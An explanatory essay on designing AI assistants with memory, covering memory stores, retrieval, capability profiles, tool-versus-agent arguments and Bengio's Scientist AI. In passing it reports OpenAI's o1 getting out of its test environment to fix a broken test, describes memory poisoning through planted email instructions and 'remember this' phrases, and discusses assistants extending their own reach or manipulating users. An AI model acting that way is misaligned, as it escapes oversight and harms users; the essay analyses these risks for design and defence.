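# Designing AI assistants that remember: memory, initiative and limits on capability

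## What a memory-equipped assistant is made of

A conversational assistant with memory is a chatbot that carries information about a user from one session into later ones. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples. Its replies come from a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. Its memory comes mostly from ordinary software around the model, which saves notes about the user and later adds some of them to the model's input.

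Suppose a user mentions in March, while planning a flight, that she is allergic to peanuts. In June she opens a new conversation and asks for a quick noodle dish. An assistant that is only a bare model receives nothing but the June request, so it could reasonably suggest pad thai with crushed peanuts. An assistant with memory can use the same model, but it has also stored a line such as "User is allergic to peanuts (said on 12 March)". Its software adds that line to the June request, and the model then gives a recipe without peanuts.

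### Why the bare model forgets

*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) treats language models in general as stateless, meaning that they keep nothing from one session to the next unless the software around them supplies the earlier information. Willison (2024), in *Training is not the same as chatting*, compared the model to a function in a computer program that takes in text, returns a continuation, and starts from nothing on the next call. This is true even within a single chat, so the application typically resends the conversation so far, or a summary of it, with every new message, as Loomba and Leong (2026) explain in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*.

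A model's weights are billions of numbers that store what it learned in training and determine how it responds to a given text. The provider sets them during training and then loads the finished file onto its servers. Willison quotes an Anthropic engineer who said that tens of thousands of servers ran one identical, unchanging file for Claude 3. Telling the assistant about a peanut allergy doesn't change the weights. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that praising a good answer doesn't either. Many providers reserve the right to train future models on users' conversations, and Willison conceded that outsiders could not be sure how they used that right. But a later training run is not a dependable way to make the assistant remember one user's allergy.

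Any information the model uses about a particular user has to be in its context window, the text it can read at once when it produces a reply. The window holds the developer's instructions, the current conversation and whatever the software has fetched from earlier conversations. Developers measure its size in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word.

Context windows have grown a great deal, which raises the question of whether an assistant needs a separate memory. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel sets out the optimistic case that an AI could learn a job without any change to its weights if its window could hold six months of work. For a personal assistant, a window that long would be expensive to use, and models tend to overlook material in the middle of a long input. Han, Yu and colleagues (2026) add in *Learning to Remember* that a bigger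 window only lets the model read more and doesn't settle what to keep, update or delete.

*Will My Assistant Remember My Allergy?* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows how an assistant can lose important facts when the running conversation serves as its memory. As a model reads, it caches intermediate results to avoid processing the same words again. On a phone, a month of conversation can make this cache larger than the model itself, so the software discards most of it. Zhu and colleagues wrote 100 conversations in which the user mentions two important facts, such as a drug allergy, among reminders and shopping lists. They cut the cache to 20% of its size before asking about the facts. A small open model recalled them 97% of the time with its full cache, but at most 1% of the time after any of the five compression methods. The best method reached 43% with 40% of the cache and needed 80%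 to reach 96.5%, which saves little memory. Earlier tests had produced much better results because the compression software was given the question in advance.

In 99% of failures, the model at least asked the user for the missing fact instead of making one up. Still, a fact that has to last should be kept in a separate store.

### From March to June

A memory store is the set of saved records about a user that persist between sessions, usually as text. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, describes its use as a loop of writing, managing and reading, and puts the loop into two equations:

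aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

In the example, x is the June request, M is the store, R is the step that reads from it and g is the current goal. The model, π, turns these into a reply, a. In the second equation, an update step, U, runs after the reply and produces the next version of the store from the old one, the message, the reply, any feedback from outside (o) and any sign of success or failure (r). Du warns that one bad entry can do damage for many steps, because the store affects each reply and the reply is then used to update the store.

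The loop begins when the user says something worth keeping. In the early version of ChatGPT's memory that Willison described, the model could call a tool mid-conversation to record a short note, called a saved memory, which the software added to later chats without displaying it. In memory synthesis, a background process instead rewrites many past conversations into a compact, updated account of the user. Willison (2025) reported that ChatGPT could behave as if it recalled earlier conversations generally, and that his old advice no longer held for paying users.

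*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommends storing each memory with a record of where it came from, when it applied and, where possible, how certain it is. "No peanuts" could mean a lifelong allergy or a week of cooking for an allergic guest, and the assistant can't tell which from the words alone. Memories also go out of date. Loomba and Leong give the example of a user who moves from Delhi to Chicago. The assistant should stop suggesting restaurants in Delhi, but it may be useful to remember that the user once lived there.

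Retrieval means selecting stored records or past conversations and placing them in the context window. It is a weak point because most systems look for records that resemble the request, and a request for noodles does not resemble a note about an allergy. In *Keep It InMind*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) built 125 tasks around such indirect requests. In one, a memory system correctly told the user about her tree-nut allergy when she asked, then gave her a macaron recipe with almond flour. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini handled 84.0% of the indirect requests when the researchers put the relevant fact in its context window. When retrieval software had to find the fact first, no configuration exceeded 16.0%, although some could recall nearly every fact when asked directly. Keeping a plain profile of at most 200 lines in the context window at all times raised the score to 68.8%.

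This result strongly supports keeping an allergy permanently in the context window. It is weaker support for keeping everything there, because the profile exposes more personal data in every conversation, space runs out, and the test did not penalize needless warnings. The 84.0% also means that the reply step can fail even when the right record is in the window.

A memory-equipped assistant also needs a way to correct its records. The user may explain that the allergy is her son's, but unless the software changes the record, it will use the old version next time. The assistant can also introduce errors itself. Loomba and Leong imagine a user with a gluten allergy who wants a bakery for a friend fond of sponge cake, and a memory system that wrongly concludes that the user no longer has the allergy. Unlike a mistake in a single reply, a mistake in the record quietly affects every later recommendation.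 European and Californian privacy law give people a right to have such records corrected, and the Californian statute counts inferences that a company uses to profile a consumer as personal information.

### Events, facts and skills

Designers have borrowed terms from psychology to describe what an assistant stores. *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (DeChant, 2025) illustrates them with human examples: remembering a trip to Paris is episodic memory, remembering that Paris is the capital of France is semantic memory, and knowing how to ride a bicycle is procedural memory.

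For the assistant in the example, an episodic record might read, "On 12 March, while planning a flight, the user said she is allergic to peanuts and asked about snacks on board." The semantic record is just "User is allergic to peanuts." A procedural record holds a way of doing something, such as "For this user's recipes, check bottled sauces for peanuts and give quantities for two." *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* classifies the same text as semantic if the software retrieves it as a fact and procedural if the software retrieves it as an instruction.

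One kind of memory can turn into another. In Du's example, a user corrects the date format on 5 January, 12 January and 1 February. From these three events, the assistant may derive a fact, that the user prefers the day before the month. The derived fact is compact and easy to apply, but if the software discards the events, nobody can check later whether three corrections justified it.

The categories also need different upkeep, which is the best practical reason to separate them. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) criticises the scheme of Sumers and colleagues for applying the same rules to facts and experiences. It argues that a fact should stand until better evidence replaces it, while an experience should fade unless it becomes part of a lasting pattern. For example, an assistant should remember an allergy even if the user hasn't mentioned it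 for a year, but it can probably forget the details of the March flight.

Skills need the most care, since they steer behaviour directly. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) studies coding agents that write and revise their own repair rules while the model stays frozen. It gives the example of a rule that fits one family of bugs but ends up in the instructions for another. Sumers and colleagues consider writing to procedural memory significantly riskier than writing to the other kinds, because it can introduce bugs or let an agent subvert its designers' intentions. Their term also covers the agent's program code and the model's weights, though, not just written skills.

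This does not make the memory store a mind. *Procedural Memory for Language Agents* (2026) calls the three-way division of memory a useful idealization even when applied to people, and Han and colleagues stress that an episode in a database is an engineered record, not a human recollection.

### Text or weights

Software could in principle teach the model about the allergy by adjusting its weights. The fact would then be available in every reply, with no retrieval step to miss it, and a lesson learned this way may carry over to new situations. But the fact would be hard to see, change or remove, because training spreads it across billions of numbers instead of storing it in a line of text that a user can read and delete. Han and colleagues rate text and databases outside the model strongest on tracing a memory's source and deleting it, and memory inside the model weakest.

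New training can also overwrite old abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A text store avoids this but has a milder version of the problem, in which an old record still exists but the software never retrieves it because it ranks too low.

In November 2026, Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues reported in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) that an open model with 27 billion weights had edited some of its own. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), the model could test each edit on itself before submitting or withdrawing it, and its best edit raised accuracy on unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. The experiment tested mathematical skill, so it offers little evidence about storing facts on individual users.

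*RADE* (2026), a proposed framework for running language models safely, makes a sensible distinction between kinds of learning. Stable patterns may eventually justify changing the model's weights, with tests to catch lost abilities, but an assistant can "learn" other things without such a change. An allergy that the user disclosed this morning and may correct this afternoon should clearly be stored as text.

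### Initiative, reach and the capability profile

Memory settles what an assistant can draw on. Designers also have to settle when it may speak or act, and what it can affect.

Initiative is the assistant's freedom to speak or act without being asked at that moment. For example, it might message the user on the morning of her next flight to suggest that she tell the airline about her allergy. Often the assistant takes initiative because of something it remembers. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) describes proactive agents as extending memory towards the user's next need, and notes that this is still a prediction based on the past.

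Reach is what the assistant can change or contact outside the conversation, such as files, email or payments. Emailing the airline and ordering the noodles both require reach. The term is narrower than "tool use". *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists calculators, search engines, code execution and external services among an agent's tools, but a calculator doesn't change or contact anything outside the conversation.

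A capability profile is the combination of memory, initiative and reach that a designer allows. A recipe helper might have saved memories, no initiative and no reach. A household shopper might have the same memories, permission to start an order every Thursday, and a payment card. If both sets of memories include a mistaken note that a peanut allergy has gone away, the recipe helper suggests a peanut sauce on the screen, where the user has a chance to notice it, while the shopper buys the sauce without that check.

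DeChant describes a similar combination in a household robot. The robot has seen its owner fetch sugar from the neighbour's apartment, and when someone asks it to bake cookies, it sets off to do the same without understanding that the owner had first asked permission. The harm comes from the robot's partial understanding of an accurate memory, together with its ability to enter the apartment.

### What memory buys, and what it costs

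The most obvious benefit of memory is that users do not have to repeat themselves. Memory also helps with longer projects. Du cites a test on linked tasks over several sessions in which agents with active memory completed over 80%, compared with about 45% for agents with only a long context window. DeChant points out that a record of past actions can also help people check what an assistant did.

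Each of these gains carries a risk. To spare users from repeating themselves, the assistant must store personal data that someone else might see or alter. Continuity preserves errors along with facts, and over many sessions the accumulated records may shift the goals the assistant effectively pursues, a change known as value drift. A long history can also create false confidence. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a collection of safety tests for agents with memory, includes a case in which an assistant treats the absence of past allergy complaints as evidence that a menu is safe.

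Storing less also has risks, since heavy compression may drop the one rare fact that matters three weeks later. Du argues that the right balance depends on the job, and contrasts a medical triage agent, where a missed allergy record could be life-threatening, with a casual recipe recommender. But a recipe recommender that forgets a user's peanut allergy could also put that user in danger.

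## Deciding how much memory, initiative and reach to allow

A designer should choose the capability profile first, because most later choices depend on it. For example, whether an assistant can safely store a supplier's bank details depends on whether it can make payments. It is also easier to add permissions than to remove ones that people have come to rely on.

Memory, initiative and reach are too broad to configure directly. Six narrower settings cover most of what a designer has to decide, and the first four concern memory:

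- How long records last: one conversation, the length of a project, a fixed period, or until the user deletes them.
- Who may write them: the user alone, the assistant with the user's consent, the assistant by itself, or anyone whose text the assistant reads.
- Which conversations draw on them: those in one project, all of one user's, or those of many users.
- Whether people can read them: as plain text that the user can open, as text that only the provider sees, or as numbers that nobody can interpret.
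- How much initiative the assistant has: it only answers, it raises things during a conversation, it sends messages between conversations, or it starts tasks.
- How far its actions reach: words on a screen, drafts, changes the user can undo, or changes the user can't undo.

The options range roughly from cautious to permissive, but the most cautious option isn't always the safest. Suppose a woman tells her email assistant in January never to give her new address to her former husband. If all records expire after 90 days, the assistant may include the address in a reply to him in May. Early expiry usually protects her privacy, but here it puts her in danger, so records that forbid something should last longer than the rest.

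### A study tutor and an email assistant

Imagine a tutor that helps a sixteen-year-old prepare for a chemistry exam in June, and an email assistant that works for a freelance designer who gets sixty messages a day. Reasonable profiles for the two might look like this:

| Setting | Study tutor | Email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| How long records last | Until the exam | Details of a thread: 30 days after it closes. Preferences and prohibitions: until the user changes them |
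| Who may write them | The tutor records exercise results. The student approves anything personal | The assistant notes facts and their source. Only the user can create a standing instruction |
| Which conversations use them | This student's chemistry sessions | This user's work account, not her personal one |
| Whether people can read them | The student reads and corrects everything. Her teacher sees scores by topic | The user reads everything, with a link to the message behind each record |
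| Initiative | Suggests revision during a session. Sends one weekly reminder if the student turns it on | Sorts mail and prepares drafts unasked. Interrupts only for senders and subjects the user has named |
| Reach | Nothing outside its own exercises | Drafts, labels and archives. The user approves each message before it goes out. No deletions or payments |

A chemistry tutor needs months of memory, because knowing in April that the student confused moles with grams in February is a large part of its job. It can record exercise results without asking because its errors do little harm. If it wrongly notes that she has mastered titration, the next quiz will probably reveal the mistake. But it should ask before keeping a remark about her parents' divorce, which could affect its tone for months without helping her with chemistry. The teacher sees only scores because a student who expects her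 teacher to read every exchange will ask fewer naive questions. The tutor has no reach because it doesn't need to submit her homework or write to anyone.

The email assistant reads text written by strangers, so the most important choice is who may write to its memory. A message might say, "Our bank details have changed. Please use this account from now on." If the assistant stores this as an instruction, a fraudster has changed how it behaves in every later session, which is a simple case of memory poisoning. It should instead record that it received this claim from a certain address on 3 May. The assistant can draft and archive freely because the user can discard a draft or retrieve an archived message. It should have less freedom to send emails because the user can't take one back after a client has read it.

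The tutor has a long memory and no reach, while the email assistant has some reach and strict rules about what enters its memory, so neither profile is simply "low".

### Tools that advise, and why they become agents

Holden Karnofsky made an early and influential argument for limiting reach in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was criticising a research group that hoped to build advanced AI with safe goals. He thought the group had overlooked the simpler option of building a tool instead of an agent.

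A tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action, A, would maximize some quantity, P, given a data set, D. The tool then displays the calculation in a form people can use, whereas the agent carries out A. Google Maps is a tool because it scores several routes and shows the best one, which the driver can ignore. Karnofsky argued that programmers can separate calculating A from carrying it out in nearly all existing software, so they could leave out the second step even in a very intelligent system. He also saw no reason to expect deliberate deception from a program whose only instruction is to calculate and display.

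The email assistant follows this rule for sending messages but not for archiving them. The argument restricts reach and any initiative that leads to action, but it doesn't restrict memory. A route planner that stored ten years of a driver's journeys would have a larger D but would still be a tool.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, applied similar reasoning to collections of systems. He argues that AI could become extremely capable as a set of services, such as translation or engineering design, with agents as just one kind of product. Designers can bound a service's task without bounding its knowledge. A translator, for example, works better if it knows a lot about the world, but it still only needs to translate. Designers can also constrain a service by limiting the resources and information that cross its boundary.

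For a personal assistant, this restricts reach, initiative and the sharing of memory between tasks. The chemistry tutor gets the student's chemistry records but nothing from their other conversations. Drexler also favours pooling experience from many deployed systems, such as self-driving vehicles. A tutoring company could reasonably pool the finding that many students confuse moles with grams, as long as it keeps each student's records separate.

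The best-known reply is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who argues that tools will lose out to agents for two reasons. The economic reason is that the person who checks a tool's work becomes the slowest part of the process. By Amdahl's law, if the person accounts for a share h of the total time, speeding up everything else can never make the process more than 1/h times faster. In Gwern's example, a human overseer who causes half the delay in a trading system limits any speedup to a factor of two. If the freelance designer takes twenty seconds to approve each of sixty replies a day, she spends twenty minutes a day on approvals, and a better model won't reduce that.

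The other reason is that agency improves intelligence itself. A system that can choose which data to examine, how long to compute and when to consult a long-term memory should learn more than one that passively receives data. Gwern also gives a short proof that an agent at its best can't do worse than a tool, because it can always decline to act. This assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful.

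The proof is valid, but it compares the best performance of each system and leaves out the damage an agent does while it learns. Gwern's evidence includes AlphaGo, a program that became superhuman at the board game Go by playing against itself. AlphaGo could lose millions of games without harming anyone, but an email assistant that experiments by sending messages can harm real clients.

Gwern's economic prediction has held up better. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, observes that AI companies are trying to build agents because their users want them. It also argues that designers don't fully control whether a model behaves like an agent, since training it to be more effective tends to push it that way. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test.

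A modest profile is fairly stable for the tutor but will be under constant competitive pressure in the email assistant. A tutor that did the exercises itself would finish sooner but teach nothing, because the student's effort is the purpose of the product. In email, most people experience the approval step as a delay and would be glad to lose it.

The approval step can stop working even while it remains in place. Gwern warns that the more people trust a tool, the less they check it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2% of drafts contain a mistake and the user reads half of them, catching every mistake she reads. Mistakes then go out in 1% of messages. A new model cuts the draft error rate to 0.5%, so she reads only one draft in ten, and mistakes go out in 0.45% of messages. The error rate in drafts has fallen by three quarters, but the rate in sent messages has fallen by only about half.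 An approval screen that highlights a new recipient, a changed amount or an unfamiliar attachment would use her limited attention better than sixty identical buttons.

### Scales of autonomy

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that risks to people grow as users hand over more control. They sort systems into five levels by how much of a program's behaviour the model determines. At the first level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between branches of the program; at the third, it chooses which functions to call; and at the fourth, it determines whether to continue with further steps. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code, and they think nobody should build systems at this level.

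This argument mainly restricts initiative. It restricts reach less precisely, because how much a model controls a program doesn't determine how much it affects the world. A model that can call only one function might rank fairly low on the scale even if that function transfers money. A model that writes and runs its own code in a sealed test environment would rank at the top, though it might affect nothing outside. The scale also has no level for memory, so an assistant that remembers nothing could rank the same as one that remembers five years of a user's life.

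*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) instead defines an agent's autonomy by the user's role. The roles, in order of increasing autonomy for the agent, are operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The paper treats the level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from the model's capability. The email assistant's user is an approver when it sends a message and an observer when it archives one. A single rating for the whole product would hide this difference, so it makes sense to rate each kind of action separately.

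In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, opposes building systems that are highly autonomous, highly general and highly intelligent all at once. He favours powerful tools that lack at least one of these properties. The models behind today's leading assistants are already general and very capable, so a product designer who accepts his argument can mainly restrict autonomy, which means limiting initiative and reach. His argument, like Mitchell's, gives little guidance on memory, such as how long an assistant should remember a user's peanut allergy.

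### Bounded effects

In bounded AI, the designer looks for a range of capability in which a system is useful in some domain but lacks the combination of abilities that would let it do unacceptable damage. People must also be able to stop the system in time, in case that judgement is wrong. The designer therefore has to consider how large the system's effects could become, inside and outside the domain, and whether anyone could interrupt them.

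If the email assistant's domain is the mailbox, the effect of archiving the wrong message stays inside it, and the user can still undo the mistake a week later. A sent message leaves the domain, and the recipient may act on it before anyone notices a mistake. Asking whether an action's effects stay inside the domain is more useful than asking whether the assistant is "autonomous", because it explains why sending needs approval and archiving doesn't.

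The approach mostly restricts reach. It also restricts initiative, since nobody is likely to interrupt an assistant that works overnight. Memory matters indirectly, because a system that starts within its bounds may exceed them as it gains skills or its aims change.

The main difficulty is showing that the bound on an assistant's capability exists. Earlier models were good at some things and surprisingly bad at others, and their weaknesses provided part of the bound. Late-2026 models have far fewer of these weaknesses, so the bound has to come mostly from the permissions and software around the model. The ability of the whole system matters because a harmless model can become a risky product once someone connects it to files, accounts and a timer.

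### An AI with no goals and no memory

Memory is much more central in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), in which Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and estimate probabilities instead of pursuing goals. They argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, affordances (the ability to act in the world) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others). The Scientist AI would keep the intelligence but have very limited affordances and no goals.

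A system can pursue a goal over time only if the goal persists somewhere. Bengio and colleagues therefore want each query to run with no memory of earlier ones, so that identical queries produce the same result. They point out that someone could turn their Scientist AI into an agent by feeding its outputs and new observations back into the next query. An ordinary assistant does roughly this whenever it updates its memory after a reply.

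The proposal is aimed at systems that might escape human control, and a chemistry tutor with no reach is unlikely to be one, so taking the argument literally and ruling out memory in every consumer assistant would be excessive. But the reasoning supports a distinction between stored facts and stored aims. "She is allergic to peanuts" gives an assistant nothing to pursue, whereas "Get her to finish her thesis by May" is an aim that could steer conversations unrelated to the thesis. Facts can be kept for years, but an aim should normally expire when its task ends. This fits another of their suggestions, to let an AI plan only over a short horizon to keep it from making complex and dangerous plans.

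The newer version of the proposal, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), requires "consequence-invariant" training, which never rewards the predictor for what happens after people receive its predictions. According to *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), an announcement from LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, this avoids a feedback loop that could teach a system to manipulate people.

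A memory store can recreate that loop without any training. If the tutor records that praise keeps the student online longer, and then praises her more, it is choosing replies by their effect on her. It should record whether her answers were right, but not how long she stayed.

The same training method separates "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so the model can learn from human writing without treating every statement as fact. The email assistant's rule about bank details applies this principle to memory.

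When the predictor is part of a larger system, Bengio and colleagues add a guardrail that compares the risk of releasing an output with the risk of withholding it. The system withholds the output if

log[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] − log[p₀ / (1 − p₀)] > α

where p₁ is the predicted probability of a specified harm if the system releases the output, p₀ is the probability if it doesn't, and α is a threshold that people choose. Suppose the predictor gives a 2% chance of harm if an email goes out and 0.1% if it doesn't. With natural logarithms, the difference is about 3.0, so a threshold of 2 would block the email.

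A guardrail like this can block an assistant's actions, but it can't make the assistant speak up. If the assistant has forgotten the user's peanut allergy and says nothing when they order satay, the guardrail has no output to block.

The 2026 paper proves that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, given certain assumptions about the training process and how rare dangerous predictors are. The result covers hidden goals in the predictor itself, but not honest mistakes or deliberate misuse, and it does not rule out using the predictor inside an agent. The paper also sets requirements for converting raw text into suitable training data, but does not provide a finished method for doing so. LawZero says it is now researching agentic extensions.

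*AI Safety* (2026) also treats the Scientist AI and system-level controls as complementary, so even this most restrictive proposal is partly a proposal for supervising agents. In its example, an agent proposes to deploy a software patch, the predictor forecasts the consequences, and a deployment layer checks the forecast against safety thresholds before allowing the action. Other, partly independent controls supplement the predictor's judgement.

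### Whether limiting one setting is enough

Bengio and colleagues claimed in 2025 that removing any one of intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness would mitigate most kinds of loss-of-control risk. They still restrict two, because agency comes in degrees and they want some redundancy. If the claim is right, a designer could allow extensive memory and initiative as long as reach stayed close to zero.

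*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* accepts the three-part description but disputes this use of it, arguing that enough intelligence can easily lead to the other two. *Tools want to become agents* describes one way this could happen. Someone asks a tool AI for the best plan using the available resources. The AI is one of those resources, perhaps the most effective, so the best plan may be to use it as an agent.

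This doesn't require any bad intent. The freelance designer might ask her email assistant how to keep her inbox empty, and it might honestly suggest that she let it send routine replies by itself. If she agrees, the assistant has extended its own reach just by giving advice.

The settings can also substitute for one another. An email assistant with no memory store can use the mailbox as its memory by searching last week's sent messages. If it can save drafts, it can leave notes for later sessions. If it can create calendar events that start new sessions, it has initiative. An assistant with no reach still affects the world through the people who read its answers, as Bengio and colleagues concede about their own design.

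How much these substitutions matter depends on the kind of failure. Most failures in today's assistants are ordinary mistakes, in which the assistant isn't trying to get around a restriction. If the assistant wrongly notes that a client wants invoices in dollars, the user can prevent the damage by correcting the note or catching the error in a draft. Against such mistakes, each limit helps by itself, even when the model is very capable.

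A capable model that pursues an unintended goal is a different problem, because the more capable it is, the more ways it may find to regain what a single limit took away. How well a limit works then depends on the other settings. Removing the memory store achieves little if the model can write files, and removing its ability to act achieves less than it seems to if the model is persuasive and its user follows its advice without checking.

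Memory, initiative and reach each carry risks of their own. An assistant with no memory can empty a mailbox in one session if it has permission to delete. A store of medical details can leak even if the assistant never acts unasked. Combining the three makes things worse because a mistake can then persist, lead the assistant to act unasked and affect other people before anyone sees it.

Limits are most likely to hold against a stronger model when software outside the model enforces them. An instruction not to send messages works only if the model follows it. If the assistant's login has no permission to send, the software blocks any attempt, although the model might find a flaw in the software or persuade the user to change the permission. A guardrail that judges each action falls between these two. It can allow more useful work than a flat ban, but Bengio and colleagues say it must be at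 least as cognitively capable as the AI it guards, so it has to be upgraded along with the assistant.

Settings also tend to loosen over time. A systems administrator commenting on Karnofsky's essay described building programs that answered a question, then letting them act with as little human input as possible once they answered reliably. The administrator learned to do this safely only through long experience and many errors, and still got surprises.

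Whenever designers loosen one setting, they need to review the other five. Giving the chemistry tutor access to the student's calendar, for example, affects its memory and initiative as well as its reach, because a calendar also stores text and can trigger reminders. Designers also need to review the settings when they switch to a stronger model, even if no setting has changed.

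## Choosing what to store, update and delete

How long records last and who may write them depend on how the software turns conversation into records. The assistant might save notes only when the user asks, extract them on its own during the chat, synthesize many chats in the background, or keep full transcripts and search them later. A product can mix these methods, but each loses different information and fails differently.

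| Way of writing | What it loses | What it costs | How its errors show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only on request | Whatever the user doesn't think to ask for | Little computing, but steady effort from the user | The assistant asks again, or overlooks something the user mentioned last month |
| Automatic extraction during the chat | Doubt, tone and circumstances | Some extra model work per message, and personal data the user may not expect it to keep | A short, confident note that is slightly wrong |
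| Background synthesis across chats | Rare details, and the link to the user's own words | Repeated model runs over many chats | A plausible portrait with a mistake that nobody can trace to a conversation |
| Full transcripts | Nothing at first, though a later search can miss things | Storage, search and the most private data | Old and new statements turn up side by side |

### What each method does to a fact

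Users rarely ask an assistant to remember things. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 2,050 memory entries from ChatGPT users who had donated their data, and found that users had explicitly requested only 84 of them, or 4%. An assistant that waited for requests would have stored few of these entries. Some users might have preferred that, since 28% of the entries contained personal data and 52% contained psychological information, such as a note about someone's fear of failure in career decisions. Most of the entries (84%) were directly grounded in what the user had said.

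A user may paste in an email that contains the words "remember this" when they only want a summary, so an apparent request to store something can be an accident. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, gave five commercial assistants the details of invented people, sometimes inside pasted text with such phrases. Microsoft's Copilot stored 39.8% of the details without the phrases and 65.1% with them. An attacker could plant such phrases on purpose, so software should accept only requests that the user typed.

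Automatic extraction can also change a fact while shortening it. *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts* (Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on pairs of statements such as "I am working at Corvida" and "I work at Corvida". In 210 of 381 pairs, the model turned the first into a permanent-sounding "works at" and left the second unchanged; the reverse never happened. Mem0, a widely studied memory system, dropped "for now" from 91 of 128 notes. The effect on later behaviour is less certain. One model acted without checking on 64% of the "works" notes and 40% of the "is working" notes, but others showed a smaller gap, no gap or a gap in the opposite direction.

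Background synthesis repeats this kind of loss every time it runs. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory, gave it the correct solutions and had it rewrite its notes after each puzzle. With those notes, its accuracy on the same puzzles fell from 100% to 54%. When it wrote the notes in one pass over all the solutions, accuracy stayed at 100%, even after 50 rounds. Notes on solving puzzles differ from facts about a person, so the size of the drop may not carry over. But a detail dropped in one rewrite is also missing from the next, so rebuilding a synthesis from the original messages is safer than rewriting the previous synthesis.

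A synthesis is also hard for the user to check. Gaertner (2026) observes in *A Durable Synthesis of You* that it is built from asides across months of chats and reflects the system's interpretation of what the user meant more than what the user said.

Full transcripts avoid these distortions. In several of Zhang and colleagues' tests, agents that reread raw records did about as well as agents with distilled lessons. But transcripts grow without limit and contain everything, including what the user said about other people. A sensible compromise is to keep transcripts for a limited time as evidence and extract a few lasting records from them, with the user's own words attached.

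### Turning one chat into records

Suppose a user writes on 3 November: "Quick dinner idea? Keep recipes short, I never read the introductions. I'm cooking at my sister's until the 20th and she only has a microwave. I'm allergic to sesame. Sorry if I'm snappy, it's been a rotten week."

| Item | Store it? | Record | Source and date | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | Yes | Wants short recipes without introductions | User's statement, 3 November | When the user changes it, or after a year without use |
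| Temporary plan | Yes | Is cooking at her sister's, with only a microwave, until 20 November | User's statement, 3 November | End of 20 November |
| Guess about mood | No | None | Model's inference from "snappy" and "rotten week" | End of the chat |
| Health fact | Yes, if she agrees | Is allergic to sesame | User's statement, 3 November, confirmed the same day | Only when the user changes it |

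The preference is harmless and useful, so the assistant can save it without asking. The assistant should save the plan with a full date, because "the 20th" will refer to a different day in December. It should also write "is cooking", since "cooks at her sister's" would suggest a permanent arrangement.

The assistant can use its guess about her mood to be a little gentler that evening, but it shouldn't store the guess. A note that she "had a rotten week" will be useless by the middle of the month. A note that she "is irritable" or "may be depressed" could affect the tone of replies for a year, and she would have no obvious way to notice. A guess about depression would also be health information, which the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives special protection.

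The allergy is in the same category, but the user stated it herself and forgetting it could hurt her. The assistant can ask, "Shall I remember the sesame allergy for future recipes?", which also gives her a chance to add how severe it is. If she declines, the assistant should still avoid sesame in this chat and tell her that it won't know about the allergy next time.

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, recommend that every write to memory be "typed, scoped, provenance-tagged, time-bounded, and revocable". Under this rule, the software labels the sesame record as a health fact, uses it only for food, links it to the message of 3 November, gives it a review date and lets the user withdraw it. When an allergy's review date arrives, the software should ask the user about it and never delete the record automatically.

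The format affects whether these details survive. In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon (2026) wrote 60 uncertain claims in two formats. One put the doubt in brackets after the claim, and the other had separate labelled fields for the claim, its source, its certainty and the date when it held. A model then had to shorten eight notes to 25 words or fewer. Claude Haiku 4.5 preserved the doubt in 30.3% of the labelled notes and 14.4% of the bracketed ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 preserved it in 56.1% and 40.8%, respectively. Making the bracketed version longer didn't help.

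Labels clearly preserve uncertainty better than brackets, but under this pressure even the labelled notes often lost it. The source, certainty and dates therefore belong in database fields that ordinary software copies unchanged, so that a summarizing model can't rewrite them.

### Updating what has changed

An explicit correction is the easiest update. If the user writes, "It's sunflower seeds, not sesame", the software can close the old record, open a new one and link both to that message. It can also use the new record to update any synthesis that mentions sesame.

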